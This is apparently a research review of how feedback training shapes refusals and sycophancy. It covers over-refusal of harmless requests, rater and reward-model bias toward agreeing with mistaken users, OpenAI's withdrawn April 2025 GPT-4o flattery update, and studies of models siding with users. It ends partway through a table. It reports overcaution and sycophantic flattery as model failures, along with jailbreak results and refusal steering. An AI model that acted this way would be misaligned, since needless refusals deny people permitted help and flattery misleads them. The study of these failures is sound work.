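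The evidence from training methods fits the simpler explanation that checkable conditions are easy to teach, whether they are negative or positive. Several conditions in Mu's rules are requirements. For example, a good response to someone considering self-harm must include an apology that acknowledges the person's emotional state, and the grader recognized such apologies 98.3% of the time. The paper also cites experiments in which penalizing wrong solutions to math problems worked as well as standard training, but a program can check the answers to math problems. In its other main example, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model chooses the better of two answers instead of applying yes-or-no prohibitions. Mu and colleagues criticize the method's principles for being so general that the model has to decide for itself what counts as harmful.

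Borderline requests are the hardest test for the theory because the prohibition is less clear there. OpenAI's current policy allows an assistant to describe car thieves' methods in broad terms but not in usable detail, and reasonable people will disagree about how much detail is usable. Even under the simplified policy in Mu's study, annotators disagreed with the automatic labels on 15% of the requests labeled as fine to answer and 10% of those labeled for outright refusal.

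People disagree even more when they have no detailed policy to follow. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) largely let Anthropic's crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When the company's researchers later checked roughly 320 comparisons, they agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. That figure isn't specific to borderline requests.

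In the running example, disagreement of this kind removes most of the effect. If raters prefer the refusal in 60% of comparisons instead of 95%, the same training raises the refusal rate from 30% to 49%. If raters are evenly split, the rate stays at 30%. So the rapid progress in the example depends on raters agreeing, which a prohibition doesn't guarantee.

Prohibitions can also conflict with one another, contrary to what the paper supposes. An assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would break none of the rules against harm but, as the Constitutional AI team observed, would be completely useless. The paper accepts that helpfulness needs positive preferences. But if a developer adds a rule against refusing harmless requests, that rule conflicts with the others when people can't agree on what is harmless.

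### Learning the form of a refusal

Refusals are easy to reward, but a model can earn that reward without learning what makes a request dangerous. If training mostly rewards the words "I can't help with that" whenever a request looks dangerous, the model only has to learn which requests look that way to score well.

Something close to this happened in Mu's first attempt to train on human scores. The model achieved a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The annotators had made no obvious mistake, but their instructions didn't specify how often their examples for harmless requests should include a bad refusal, and the data ended up with three times as many examples where refusing was right as where it was wrong. These safety comparisons had this effect even though they made up only 1% of the reward model's data. The team fixed the worst of the problem by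 including a refusal among the inferior answers to each harmless request. The corrected model, shown in the table, still refused to explain how to steal a base in baseball.

The corrected model did better on XSTest, a public set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. It answered 95.5% of the 198 questions the team used, while the rule-based version answered 99.5%. Over-refusal rates, like refusal scores, therefore depend heavily on the test.

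For the harmlessness half of Anthropic's 2022 human-feedback study, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke the model into bad behavior and mark the more harmful of two answers. A reward model trained mainly on these judgments did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful answer to an ordinary request, and one trained mainly on helpfulness did equally badly on harm. A model that had learned to recognize harm should do no worse than chance on harmless requests, so the first result suggests that the model had learned to favor unhelpful answers as such. Bai and colleagues later reported in the Constitutional AI paper that the crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, and that the assistant could get stuck giving them for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request.

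Training on both kinds of data together largely resolved the conflict, and larger reward models handled the mixture better. There is also some evidence that harmlessness data teaches more than refusing. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that reward models trained only on harmlessness data did poorly where an appropriate answer should beat a refusal. However, they outperformed the reward models trained on helpfulness data on tests built around answers that seem helpful but are misleading or imprecise, a result that a preference for refusals alone would not explain.

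Research on the inside of models offers another kind of evidence. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that in 13 openly available chat models, refusal depended largely on a single direction in the model's internal activity, something like the position of one dial. Turning the dial up made the models refuse harmless requests as well. This shows that refusing is simple to represent, but it leaves open how well the model judges harm before refusing. The finding is often taken to show that refusal is superficial, and *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on getting models to offer constructive alternatives when they refuse, describes recent work that treats refusal-centered safety as shallow and brittle. That conclusion may not follow from the finding, since a sophisticated judgment could determine where the dial is set.

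Requests with disguised intent test that judgment better, and models have done worse on them. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that in the company's tests of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of disallowed cybersecurity requests, while GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%.

### Grading the answer instead of the refusal

OpenAI came to accept much of this criticism. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to refuse, fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem but refused the other, which was worded a little more suspiciously. The information was equally dangerous both times, so o3 was responding to the user's apparent intent rather than to what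 its answer would make possible.

Their alternative, safe completion, rewards the assistant for being as helpful as it can within the policy. One grader scores the answer's safety $s$ from 0 to 1, with partial marks for minor violations, and another scores its helpfulness $h$ on the same scale. The reward is the product:

$$r = h \times s.$$

A dangerous answer has $s = 0$ and earns no reward, however useful it is. A curt refusal is safe but earns little because $h$ is low. Suppose a curt refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness, and an answer that explains the general principles, omits the dangerous specifics and suggests where to get proper training scores 0.6. If both are fully safe, the second earns six times the reward. Refusing is still the right response to some requests, but a refusal now has to include an explanation or an alternative to score well.

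The researchers trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training. Human reviewers, who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. The share of answers they considered clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model.

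Safety scores from OpenAI's automatic graders also improved on ambiguous requests but fell slightly on openly malicious ones. Helpfulness scores on malicious requests rose sharply too, partly because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest possible mark.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 this way. Graders rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers to biology questions as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the matched pair is better evidence for the method itself.

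Safe completion addresses the criticism that training rewards only the form of a refusal, but it makes responses harder to grade. A grader has to read the whole answer, rather than just the first few words, and decide whether the content would materially help someone do harm. That can depend on whether the instructions would work. Yuan's team also found intent hard to classify when they sorted requests for their evaluation, and their classifier sometimes labeled arguably ambiguous requests as malicious.

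The results since then have been mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra claims that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. That claim covers difficult requests from real use and from people deliberately testing the model, but Astra's rate of refusing harmless biology requests doubled. OpenAI has also trained Astra to apply a stricter boundary to users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. The right response to an ambiguous request can therefore depend on who is asking, which a rater can't see from the request.

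## How raters' preferences can reward sycophancy

Suppose a user writes that India grew the most rice in 2020 and asks for a paragraph about it. One answer provides the paragraph, and another points out that China grew more. A content policy about harm doesn't cover this kind of mistake, so the rater has to decide which answer is more helpful. A rater who doesn't know the figures may well choose the answer that did what the user asked, and one who knows them may still find the correction curt.

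Even a slight leaning of this kind matters. Take a starting model that agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, the same rate at which the model in the earlier example refused harmful requests. Suppose that raters prefer the agreeing answer in 62% of comparisons. (These numbers are invented too.) The odds of preferring it are about 1.6 to 1, so the reward gap is about 0.5. With β = 2,

$$\text{new odds} = \frac{0.3}{0.7} \times e^{2 \times 0.5} \approx 1.16,$$

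which is an agreement rate of 54%. The optimization strength that raised refusals from 30% to 99.4% has also produced a model that agrees with mistaken users more often than it corrects them. Gentler training is a poor remedy. At β = 0.5 agreement would rise only to 35%, but refusals would reach only 66%.

This argument depends on the 62% figure. Researchers have looked for a bias toward sycophancy in raters' choices and in the reward models trained on them, but they disagree about how large it is and when it appears.

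### Raters' choices in Anthropic's data

The claim that raters reward sycophancy rests largely on work by Sharma and colleagues, who tested five assistants (Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2). The assistants gave an argument or a poem more positive feedback when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and more negative feedback when the user disliked it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

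All five assistants had gone through feedback training, but they had much else in common, so the team turned to the raters' choices themselves. They sampled 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, the public release of the crowdworker judgments Anthropic collected in 2022. GPT-4 labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The team then fitted the formula

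$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big),$$

where $\phi_i$ is +1 if the first answer has more of feature $i$, −1 if it has less, and 0 if there is no difference. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the difference in reward written as a weighted sum of differences in features. To estimate the weights $\alpha_i$, the team used Bayesian logistic regression. It starts from the assumption that each weight is probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, and then works out which weights the data support.

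The fitted formula used 23 features and predicted 71.3% of the crowdworkers' choices in comparisons it hadn't seen. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors, although which feature came first depended on the details of the analysis. The crowdworkers also favored truthful responses, which people who cite the study often leave out.

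The effects were modest. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 points, which would raise a 50% chance to 56%. In the running example, if the preference were 56% instead of 62%, agreement would rise from 30% to 41%.

Even that figure may overstate the reward for sycophancy, because it holds everything else equal. When the user is wrong, an answer can't both match the user's belief and be truthful, so sycophancy is rewarded overall only if the reward for matching outweighs the lost reward for truth. The feature also covers correct beliefs and preferences an assistant should respect, such as a wish for a shorter poem. The regression therefore shows that raters liked answers that matched the user's views, but not how often they chose such an answer when it was wrong.

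In a second experiment, Sharma's team collected 266 misconceptions and compared a persuasive answer endorsing each one with two truthful answers, a bare correction and a correction with an explanation. To make each endorsement persuasive, they generated 4,096 drafts and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the endorsement above the bare correction 95% of the time, but this comparison was uneven because only the endorsement had been written to persuade. The explained correction usually beat the endorsement, but for the misconceptions hardest to recognize as false, the endorsement still won 45% of the time.

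Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Most of their errors probably happened because they didn't recognize the misconception and had no internet access to check it, rather than because they preferred agreement. They were judging answers to somebody else's mistake, so they had little reason to find the endorsement flattering.

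Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N sampling with up to 32 drafts reduced two kinds: adopting a user's suggested answer and repeating a user's wrong attribution. But biased feedback and the repetition of wrong attributions both increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so the reward model can't be its only source.

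The team also added a short exchange to the start of each conversation before scoring it, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. With this addition, the same reward model consistently selected less sycophantic answers. The model could evidently distinguish many of the sycophantic answers from the others, but its ordinary scores didn't penalize them enough.

### From a rater's bias to a model's behavior

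Shapira and colleagues work out when a bias in raters' choices will make a trained model more sycophantic. They first take the reward as given and ask what optimizing it does. Let $A$ equal 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't. The change in the rate of agreement is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(A,\; e^{\beta r}\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta r}\right]},$$

with both the covariance and the average taken over the starting model's own answers. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so training increases sycophancy exactly when agreement tends to go with a high weight $e^{\beta r}$. In the running example the fraction comes to 0.24, which is the rise from 30% to 54%. At low β, only the difference in average reward matters.

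The next step is to trace that difference in reward back to raters. Only a mixed pair, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, directly compares agreement with correction. For each mixed pair, let $P$ be the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. Shapira's mixed-pair bias statistic is the average of the log odds:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P}{1-P}\right].$$

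If the Bradley-Terry model describes raters correctly and there is enough data, $B$ equals the reward gap. In the running example, where $P$ is always 0.62, both are 0.5. If the Bradley-Terry model is only approximately correct, the gap is still positive whenever $B$ exceeds a margin that grows with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs.

Because the statistic averages log odds, it can disagree with a simple count of wins. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because the agreement there is grotesque. They win 54% of comparisons overall, but the log odds are about 0.41 in the ordinary pairs and −4.6 in the tenth, so $B$ is about −0.1 and light training would reduce agreement. So a count of how often raters chose the sycophantic answer is an imperfect guide to what training will do.

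This bias favors whatever the user believes, so a dataset with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users could still teach a reward model to favor answers that agree with each user.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might have such a bias. An answer that agrees with the user may seem kinder, or the rater may share the user's misconception. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, as with thumbs-up clicks. They offer this as a conjecture and don't test it.

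They did measure how often reward models favor agreement, using questions from the test set that Sharma's team had built, in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's first one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, agreeing answers scored higher on average than corrections. The share was similar across reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when the user suggested one.

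So these reward models favored the correction on most prompts. Even the 30 to 40% may not purely reflect a preference for agreement. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so they may have differed in warmth or confidence, and the team didn't control for length. One sample prompt asks for the assistant's favorite color and suggests blue, which leaves nothing to correct. The reward models were small (0.4 to 7 billion parameters), and companies often use much larger ones.

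The team then checked whether the measured bias predicts behavior. They split the prompts by whether agreement or correction had scored higher on average, and applied best-of-N to answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the rest. This result isn't surprising, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the final answers, but it does show that a bias measured on answers written to instructions carries over to answers a model gives without such instructions. The second model was also more sycophantic after full feedback training than before it.

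### A penalty for agreement

If the reward for agreement causes the problem, a developer could subtract it. Shapira and colleagues propose replacing the reward $r$ with $r - \lambda A$ on prompts where the user is wrong. They prove that, with a suitable λ, this is the smallest change to ordinary training that keeps agreement from rising. In the two-class case, λ equals the reward gap. Subtracting 0.5 from every agreeing answer in the running example gives the two classes equal rewards, so agreement stays at 30%. The penalty keeps training from making sycophancy worse but doesn't remove the sycophancy already in the starting model.

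It also requires two judgments during training: whether the user is wrong, and whether the answer agrees. The second is hard because an answer can endorse a claim by omission, and neutrality can be difficult to tell from soft agreement. Suppose a detector misses three in ten of the agreeing answers (another invented number). With β = 2 and a penalty of 0.5, agreement rises from 30% to 39%, and more than half of the remaining agreeing answers are of the kind the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues warn that training against a noisy detector can exploit its errors in this way. They cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N, but leave testing their own version to future work.

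Knowing when the user is wrong may be the greater obstacle. Penalizing all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right. A developer who could reliably tell which users are right would already have solved much of the problem of detecting sycophancy.

### Agreement bias in newer reward models

A cleaner measurement would use questions that the reward model already gets right. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. They kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. Then they added a user's suggestion and checked whether the reward model now favored the suggested answer.

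| Reward model | Sides with a user who is wrong | Sides with a user who is right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The first column should be zero, since each reward model had picked the right answer unaided. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, sided with users about equally often whether they were right or wrong, so its errors may come from general unreliability as much as from deference. The AllenAI model is a clearer case of deference, because it almost never contradicted users who were right but sided with users who were wrong more than half the time. Skywork-Qwen-8B, which is the same size, did far better, which suggests the bias depends heavily on how developers build a reward model. Developers had curated the training data for the newer models, so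 these scores are at best an indirect measure of what raters think.

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by finding a direction in the reward model's internal activity that separated agreeing from disagreeing answers, then subtracting it. This worked reasonably well for some other biases, including one that bears on honesty. The reward models had favored a wrong answer stated directly over the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure", and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was the hedged one. Removing a direction for hedging reduced that penalty. But for agreement, the team found no setting that reduced deference to mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or doing other damage. The reward models seem to represent warranted and unwarranted agreement in much the same way.

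### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

Most real users who state a claim aren't repeating a misconception from a test set. If they are usually right, raters who favor agreement may just be favoring correct answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), makes the strongest case for this reading.

They examined three sets of human comparisons. Sharma's team had already analyzed the first, HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public website who compare two chatbots' answers. Community Alignment, which several of the same researchers helped create, asks annotators in five countries to choose among four answers and is meant to capture differences in values. The researchers kept all 41,783 sampled examples in which the user made a claim. A language model classified each claim as valid, invalid, contested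 and so on, and rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 test examples, the model matched the majority judgment of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

The main measure, the margin, is how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival minus how often it was less agreeable. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons, less agreeable in 24.9%, and equally agreeable in the rest, for a margin of about +10.6 percentage points. The table gives the margin for each dataset, both overall and for some specific kinds of claim.

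| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. HH-RLHF and Community Alignment fit that description well, since the margin in favor of agreement is much larger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. In Community Alignment, the margin for invalid moral claims is negative. Raters also penalized answers that wrongly challenged valid claims. In Chatbot Arena, only the preferred answer made this error in 2.2% of comparisons, and only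 the rejected answer made it in 6.3%.

Chatbot Arena fits the description less well, since the largest margin in the table, +23.4%, is for invalid moral claims. One of the team's examples shows why such cases are difficult. A tenant's daughter has fallen ill after the landlord ignored black mold for six months, and the tenant plans to wreck the landlord's ratings with reviews from multiple accounts. The tenant deserves sympathy but isn't justified in posting fake reviews, and an answer that makes this distinction will sound less supportive than one that doesn't object to the plan.

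Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, the arrangement Shapira's team expected to produce the most bias. But comparing the datasets can't test this conjecture, because they also differ in their instructions, users and mix of claims. In addition, the two answers in a Chatbot Arena pair usually come from different models, which may differ in quality as well as agreeableness.

Raters also leaned further toward the agreeable answer when the user seemed defensive or wanted validation. In Chatbot Arena, the margin for valid claims was +21.8% with such users and +13.4% with users who invited criticism. For invalid claims from users who invited criticism, the margin was −3.5%, so voters preferred answers that challenged the claim. The bias appeared even in Community Alignment, where the margin for invalid factual claims was +10.1% among American annotators, though from only 375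 comparisons.

### Automated judges and user profiles

Shapira and colleagues think their results support relying on written rules or a model's judgments, as developers have done for refusals, because neither has to inherit raters' biases. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that an automated judge can acquire such a bias in another way.

Researchers asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for desirable qualities such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony told the judge to favor answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 qualities, the researchers then trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with a judge that rewarded the quality and another with a judge that rewarded its opposite.

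After 1,000 steps, the models trained toward the 20 qualities agreed inappropriately with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained toward the opposites and 37.9% for those trained with a neutral judge. The gap of about 3 points between the first two groups was small but appeared for every quality. It had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10, as expected if optimization amplifies a bias in the reward. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points.

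The team chose the 20 qualities because they expected a judge scoring for them to reward agreement. With 20 randomly chosen qualities, the gap was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. So automated judges don't inevitably reward agreement, but a developer who tells one to reward supportive answers without mentioning accuracy may get more of it, because of the instructions rather than any human rater.

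Some sycophancy also comes from information that an assistant receives after training. In a third experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages written to invite unwarranted agreement, with or without a paragraph describing the user. A matching profile placed just before the message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference. A long earlier conversation in the voice of a particular person raised agreement by about 2 points, even when that person wasn't the user, while a long series of unrelated science and coding questions lowered it slightly.

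The invented users expressed their preferences more plainly than real people do, so a profile probably has a smaller effect in ordinary use. The experiment also doesn't show why models respond to profiles this way, and feedback training may have taught some of them to do so. But the results do mean that an assistant can become more sycophantic when a company adds a memory feature, even if what raters reward stays the same.

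The differences between models were much larger than the effect of a profile. Without a profile, inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 47.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the grader was itself a Gemini model. Some developers had evidently found ways to keep this kind of agreement rare, whatever raters reward. But Claude Opus 4.6 went along with 24% of the false premises in Anthropic's own test, so a near-perfect score on one test of unwarranted agreement doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

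### How far to narrow the claim

The strongest evidence against the claim that raters reward sycophancy comes from counting only inappropriate agreement. In HH-RLHF, only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately in 8.8% of comparisons, and only the rejected answer did so in 6.4%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report the difference, 2.3 points after rounding, as a sign that the signal is weak. The corresponding differences are 2.0 points for Chatbot Arena and 0.1 for Community Alignment.

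These differences are small largely because in most pairs, either both answers agreed inappropriately or neither did, so those pairs don't show which kind of answer raters prefer. The two-class rule depends on how raters choose when the answers differ, and 8.8 against 6.4 means that they chose the sycophantic answer in 58% of those pairs. The table repeats the calculation for each dataset and applies the result to the running example, with a model that starts at 30% agreement.

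| Dataset | Raters chose the sycophantic answer | Agreement after, β = 2 | Agreement after, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 45% | 91% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 40% | 78% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 31% | 33% |

A preference that looks negligible as a 2-point difference can therefore still do harm under strong optimization. The 58% is also not far from the 62% assumed in the running example. The calculation is rough because it pools many kinds of prompt, and because raters may have chosen some sycophantic answers for other merits, such as clearer writing, which a good reward model could learn to credit separately.

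The labels are also uncertain. When the team had two other language models repeat the grading, pairs of graders gave the same judgment on only 71 to 78% of answers about whether the answer was inappropriately agreeable. Random grading errors would pull the measured preferences toward 50%, so the true preferences could be stronger than they appear. All three graders, however, found that preferred answers were more agreeable on average in every dataset.

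In some widely used datasets, when one answer endorses a claim it shouldn't and the other doesn't, raters choose the endorsement slightly more often than not. This bias seems to be worst when the error is hard to spot, the user is defensive, or the question is a moral one about the user's own life. For hard-to-spot errors, at least, much of the bias probably comes from raters failing to notice the error. "Raters reward sycophancy" is still too strong as a general statement about people, because raters also reward truth, usually prefer a well-explained correction when they can recognize the error, and showed almost no preference for unwarranted agreement in Community Alignment.

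Raters who never reward unwarranted agreement might still produce a sycophantic model. If most users' claims in a dataset are valid, agreement will earn reward for good reasons, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could learn from this that agreeing is good in general. Fein and colleagues tried and failed to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement inside reward models, which fits that explanation, but neither team trained a model to test it. The direct test would be to train one reward model on comparisons in which the user is right and another on a balanced set, then see which favors agreement with users who are wrong.

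## What happened when users' own approval became the signal

Shapira and colleagues suspected that people favor agreement most when they judge replies to their own messages, as ChatGPT users do when they click thumbs-up. In April 2025 OpenAI released a model it had trained partly on such clicks, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT at the time, and OpenAI updated it every few months. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's fullest account of what went wrong. For each update, OpenAI tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in one model. Its reinforcement learning used several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety, compliance with the Model Spec and being liked by users. The weight of each reward helped determine how the model behaved.

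The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This was reasonable to try, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and users often know things a rater doesn't, such as whether the suggested code ran.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which OpenAI tracked a small number of users' clicks, their choices between answers and how much they used the model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said users preferred the answers of one candidate, which OpenAI called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

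Staff who tried the model by hand were less happy with it. According to OpenAI, some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but the hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. The employees interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the good results with users outweighed the testers' unease.

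OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was praising everything. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and on April 28 it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

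OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some updates early. It also said it would treat problems with personality, hallucination or deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had also promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when using feedback.

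These promises show how differently OpenAI had treated sycophancy and harmful requests. Tests of whether a model would help malicious users could already block a launch. OpenAI used tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for it.

### Two rewards that disagreed

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the shift larger.

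The two-class rule shows how this can happen without any dramatic change to the training. Suppose that the primary reward has a reward gap of −0.5 for flattery and that users' clicks have a gap of +1. If clicks make up a share $w$ of the total reward, the combined gap is

$$(1-w)(-0.5) + w(1) = 1.5w - 0.5,$$

which turns positive once $w$ exceeds one third. Take a starting model that flatters the user in 20% of its answers, and train it with β = 10. If clicks make up 30% of the reward, flattery falls to 13%. If they make up 40%, it rises to 40%. (These numbers are invented.) Several small changes to the weights could each look harmless and still reverse the balance together, which fits OpenAI's remark that every change had looked beneficial on its own.

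If OpenAI's explanation is right, one of its rewards had restrained the behavior that another encouraged. Whose judgments a developer uses therefore matters a great deal. Raters follow instructions and usually compare several answers to a stranger's question, while users typically see one answer, have a personal stake in it, and decide whether to click.

The episode is weaker evidence about paid raters, because OpenAI doesn't say what its primary reward consisted of. It may have included written rules and automated graders as well as raters' comparisons.

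It also can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks, because OpenAI made several changes at once. The company thinks each may have contributed, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. It's also unclear how new this use of the clicks was. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using them this way for the first time, since it had collected them for years. But OpenAI's first statement described clicks as a regular part of how it teaches its models.

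Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the March version that OpenAI restored, so the earlier mix of rewards had evidently not held sycophancy in check very well. The explanation also rests on the word of OpenAI and its employees. The company's account gives no reward weights, click data or sycophancy scores that outsiders could use to check it.

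### How often models take the user's side

Unlike the GPT-4o episode, an experiment can show whether people prefer an answer because it takes their side. The main evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a preprint then published in *Science* in March 2026.

The team first measured social sycophancy in 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, using three sets of text. The first had about 3,000 requests for personal advice, each paired with an answer from a Reddit user or a professional columnist. The second had 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and the team chose only posts whose authors the forum had found at fault. The third had about 6,500 statements describing harmful or dishonest actions. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* mentions one case in which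 a user had kept someone waiting on a video call for 30 minutes to see them suffer.

Press accounts differ on the main result. Fortune (2026) and Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) both reported that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* repeats that wording, but its chart captions give the gaps in percentage points.

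The counts in the preprint show that the 49% figure is a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. On the advice questions, people endorsed the user's actions 39.1% of the time. A relative increase of 49% would bring that to about 58%, but even the least affirming model reached 77.2%, and the average across models was 87.4%. The models were therefore about 48 percentage points above people, or more than twice as likely to endorse the user. Stanford says the 49% covers both the advice questions and the Reddit posts, so it is probably the average of the gaps on those two sets, about 48 and 51 points. A relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, because the human rate there was zero by design.

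These percentages cover only the replies that an automated judge classified as explicitly endorsing or explicitly rejecting what the user had done. That excludes 68% of the human answers and between 57% and 86% of each model's. Across all answers, models endorsed the user about 25% of the time on average and people 12%. Models explicitly rejected the user's actions only about 3% of the time, compared with 19% for people. Much of the gap therefore comes from how rarely models tell users they are wrong. Not all of this is sycophancy, since some of the users had done nothing wrong.

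On the Reddit posts, models cleared the user in 51% of cases. The correct answer was the same for every post, so a model that answered at random would have cleared the user 50% of the time. The average could therefore reflect poor moral judgment as much as deference. The Decoder reports a range from 18% for Google's Gemini to 79% for Qwen, an open model. On the harmful actions, the average was 47% but Qwen had the lowest rate, 22%, so a model that sides with users on one kind of question may not do so on another.

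### Effects on the people who asked

Cheng and colleagues then tested how these answers affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants each read one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum and imagined having written it. In one of the dilemmas, a man had told relatives about his wife's pregnancy at Christmas in his brother's home, three weeks after the brother's wife had miscarried. Participants then read either GPT-4o's original answer, which took the author's side, or a version rewritten to say the author was in the wrong.

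In a second experiment, 800 participants each recalled a conflict of their own, such as a sibling's hurt at not being invited to a party, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to politely treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. Afterward, participants rated how right they had been, whether they should apologize or otherwise repair things, and what they thought of the model. The table shows how ratings differed between people who got the supportive version and those who got the critical one.

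| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
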